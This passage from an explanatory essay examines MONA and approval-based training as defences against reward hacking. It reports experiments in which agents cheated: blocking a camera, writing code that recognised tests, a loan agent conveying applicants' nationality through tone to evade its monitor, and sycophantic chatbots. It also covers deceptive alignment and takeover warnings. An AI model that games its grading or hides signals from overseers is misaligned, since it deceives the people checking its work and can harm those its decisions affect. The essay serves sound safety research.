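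Penalising a model's visible reasoning can make that reasoning less informative, because the model may stop mentioning something that still affects its decisions. But the penalty does not seem to have caused the concealment in this experiment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still conveyed it through tone. The researchers suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

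### How often the agents cheated

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) took the final figures for a neural network version of the grid task from MONA's released data. Heath then replaced the ideal forecasts with those of simple models trained to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or cheating.

| Training | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
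| MONA with ideal forecasts | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned forecasts (Heath's best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence that learned forecasts are safe. Heath points out that an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat at it. The run also lasted only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and longer training might have produced a competent agent or a cheating one. Most of Heath's settings had only one run.

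Farquhar and colleagues have better evidence that MONA changes an agent's incentives. In one experiment, they started with an agent that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed this behaviour, so the method does more than keep an agent from discovering the trick.

MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, some agents wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The researchers noticed this and so could discourage it by penalising long programs.

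### What the method gives up

An agent trained with MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than one trained to maximise the total. In all three environments, the MONA agent missed only reward that the researchers did not want it to earn. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how much worse MONA would perform when a strange plan is also a good one.

Farquhar and colleagues give Move 37 as an example of such a plan. The Go program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol in 2016, and experts first took it for a blunder but later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer forecasting the move's value would probably have scored it low, so a program trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning to play it.

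Developers can compromise by letting the agent get credit for rewards a few steps ahead. In Camera Dropbox, agents with a longer horizon tended to be better at getting boxes into the hole but were also more likely to cheat. When the researchers added errors to the forecasts, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, agents with certain horizons performed well without cheating. But the researchers could find those horizons only because they knew what cheating looked like.

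Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer follow. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

### Forecasts that depend on results

Trying a step and seeing what happens would be an easier way to forecast its value. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this on the loan task. They gave the agent's summary to a separate copy of the model that was not learning, and based approval on how good that copy's decision was. The cheating returned because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to the decision that matched the applicant's nationality.

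This result matters for automatic step labels such as Math-Shepherd's, which also depend on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues rule out such labels as a source of approval. A developer who wants MONA's protection has to obtain judgements that do not depend on results, and these are the hardest to check.

Better forecasters can cause a similar problem. An overseer might ask traders in a prediction market to estimate how well each loan summary will work. The traders could notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score without telling the overseer about the signal.

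### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, had already criticised Holden Karnofsky's version of the idea. In that version, an AI thinks in isolation and then proposes a step, such as sending an email. An overseer sometimes judges the proposal before anyone carries it out, and training adjusts only the thinking that led to it. Shah confirmed in the discussion of MONA that this is the same idea.

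Byrnes agrees that approving steps solves the narrow problem it addresses. If an AI gained a little influence by chance and did better as a result, it would get no reward for that, so training would not push it to seek more. Byrnes's main doubt is whether an AI trained this way could do anything significant.

Suppose the AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. The question may be excellent, but an overseer who has not followed the design cannot tell it from many others that sound just as sensible. If, for example, one proposal in 1,000 would advance the project, and the overseer approved 95 per cent of useful proposals and 5 per cent of useless ones, only about 2 per cent of the approved proposals would be useful.

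The objection depends on how many proposals are useful to begin with. In the same calculation, if one in three is useful, about 90 per cent of the approved ones will be. A language model that has learned from human work may start closer to one in three. Byrnes expects advanced AI to learn in a way more like the human brain, and says that the conclusions may not apply to language models.

Steps that gather information are also hard to judge. An AI might propose buying a $225 document on laser safety because it is unsure of the rules. The overseer can judge whether a person would be unsure, but not whether the AI is. Training therefore rewards the AI for sounding reasonably unsure, whether or not it needs the answer.

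A reader of Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's post raised a related worry, that agents would learn to please the judges without getting anything done. Shah replied with the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. An overseer might carelessly approve a click on the menu, but would then see the mistake and approve going back. Shah expected such an agent to be inefficient but not useless, and would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each click. This answers the worry well for mistakes that show up at once, but not for the bolt supplier, where the overseer may never find out that a better question was available.

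Byrnes also objects that an AI able to predict the future will be better at predicting what an overseer will approve, so it may come to care about the future too. Training would not remove its aims about the future as long as they led to approved steps. Those aims could cause problems in a new situation, much as CoinRun's agent ran past the coin once the coin had moved. Karnofsky replied that this is noticeably less likely than problems from rewarding an AI for pursuing unintended outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA offers no guarantee against problems from such aims.

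Byrnes also questions the word "process". An AI might think for five hours where nobody can see and then print one proposal. The proposal is a step in the project but also the outcome of those five hours, so an overseer who approves it is supervising both a process and an outcome. Shorter steps reduce the problem, but Byrnes doubts that an AI allowed very little hidden thinking could do much useful work.

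### Whether imitating people is safer

A developer who trusts neither outcome scores nor forecasts could train a system only to imitate people. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even a very advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. An imitator's task is to be indistinguishable from a person, so it would fail if it did something no person would do.

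Much of Cohen and Hutter's case consists of replies to six arguments for the opposite view, all of which they think are mistaken. The concern in most of them is that some part of the imitator could develop its own aims and take control of the imitator's behaviour. One example is deceptive alignment, in which a system imitates well during training only because this serves another goal.

This conclusion depends on the imitation staying accurate in unfamiliar situations. Recordings show what people do with ordinary abilities and power, so an imitator with thousands of copies of itself would have to extrapolate what a person would do in that position. Even a perfect prediction might not be reassuring, since some people would abuse that much power.

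In *Against mimicry*, an older essay on Arbital, Paul Christiano considers a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does the same. He finds the idea more sensible than it first appears but "ultimately seriously flawed". One difficulty is that people and machines have different abilities. A robot with a weak grip may drop a glass if it lifts it the way its user does. With a grip that weak, the user would need two hands, but the user has never had to demonstrate a two-handed lift. When an exact copy is impossible, the developer has to decide which inexact copy is best, and the one that looks most human may be a bad choice.

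Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes a compromise between imitation and approval, in which the machine learns tasks that it and the person can each do in a way the other could copy. The person might lift a glass with two hands, for example. This avoids impossible demonstrations but limits the machine to what both can do, so developers would need further stages of training to go beyond that.

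Imitation may also limit how capable a system becomes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to exceed the abilities of the people it learned from. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can do better under ideal conditions. If the forecast for each action equals the reward an expert would earn after it, an agent that always picks the best-scoring action will do at least as well as the expert. It can correct bad choices by the expert that a perfect imitator would repeat.

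In practice, developers often combine imitation with rewards. They first train a model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the original model. A simple version of the penalty for choosing an action is

β × log(1/q)

Here *q* is the probability the original model gives the action, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an action with a probability of one in 1,000 receives a penalty of about 0.7 points. If gaming the reward measure with that action earns more than 0.7 extra points, the system still gains by taking it.

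Cohen, Hutter and colleagues argue in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2025) that such a penalty cannot reliably control an advanced system. A good predictor is uncertain in unfamiliar situations, so it gives some probability to many actions that the people it learned from would never take. The penalty for those actions can be too small to prevent them. Cohen and Hutter's case for imitation therefore does not automatically extend to a model that began as an imitator and then learned from rewards.

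### How much harm reward hacking has done

Reward hacking already affects people who use AI. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of chatbots that say what users want to hear because human raters have rewarded such answers. This kind of reward hacking happens within a single step, so MONA would not stop it.

The longer schemes that MONA addresses have mostly appeared in experiments. The 2025 loan agent discriminated by nationality without its monitor noticing, which would seriously harm real applicants. In the 2026 experiment on judging answers, the model began repeating identical critiques, which mainly spoiled its own training. These cases show that ordinary training can produce hidden or useless behaviour, but not how often it does so in systems that people rely on. Shah wrote in early 2025 that not much serious reward hacking was happening.

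Christiano's earlier proposals for training AI on approval influenced MONA, and Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2019 essay by Christiano for the worry that agents may learn to seem good without being good. In November 2026 Christiano gave a much more urgent warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, 2026, *‘Sock puppets’*). Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. This is an experienced researcher's forecast, not a measurement of harm. If it is right, developers have little time to find out whether approving steps works outside small experiments.

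### When the overseer cannot see inside the box

A learner who cannot see how a puzzle box works has good reason to copy a strange step. When an overseer grades a machine's steps, the overseer may be the one who cannot see how they work, and that ignorance has different consequences.

Suppose a machine has examined a clear box and worked out that only the front door matters. Its overseer has seen only opaque boxes, and people always poked a rod into the top hole first. When the machine goes straight to the door, the overseer thinks it has skipped a step and gives it a low score. After enough training, the machine pokes the rod into the top hole too. It has learned the same useless habit as a child who overimitates, although it never copied a demonstration and had the information to do better.

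| | The step looks familiar | The step looks strange |
|---|---|---|
| **The step helps** | The overseer approves a useful step | The overseer rejects a better method |
| **The step does nothing** | The overseer approves a useless habit | The overseer rejects a useless step |

An overseer who cannot see how a step affects the outcome can judge it only by whether it resembles what a human would do. That overseer would reject AlphaGo's Move 37, which was unfamiliar but effective (top right of the table), and approve the poke into the puzzle box's top hole, which was demonstrated but useless (bottom left). A scorer that compares steps with a human solution makes the same two mistakes.

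The rule for copying an unexplained step, p × L > c, shows when this matters. With food worth 10 points and a step that costs 1, the machine may estimate a 2 per cent chance that the step matters while the overseer estimates 30 per cent. Approval makes the machine act on the overseer's estimate. Performing the step then loses an average of 0.8 points each time if the machine is right, and gains an average of 2 if the overseer is right.

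Approving steps is most useful when the overseer knows something that isn't apparent from the machine's results. For example, a machine that cooks cassava and is rewarded for meals that taste good and upset nobody's stomach would learn only to boil the roots. An overseer who knows the traditional method would also insist on washing the roots and waiting, even without knowing that these steps remove cyanide. But the same overseer would reject a quicker method that removed the cyanide just as well.

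An obvious remedy is to make the box clear for the overseer too. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a machine could explain why a step is a good idea before the overseer judges it, but they warn that this can make cheating within a single step more likely. Anyone can see the barrier in a clear box, whereas the explanation comes from a system that was rewarded in training for winning approval. An explanation is more useful if the overseer can check it independently, for example by putting a rod into the top hole to see whether the rod stops.

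Most of the puzzle-box studies apply to overseers only by analogy, because they were not designed to test them. The puppet experiments come closest, because the children were judging someone else's steps. Those who protested seem to have thought the puppet had broken a rule. An overseer who rejects a better method because it seems to break a rule may keep rejecting it after seeing exactly how it works.
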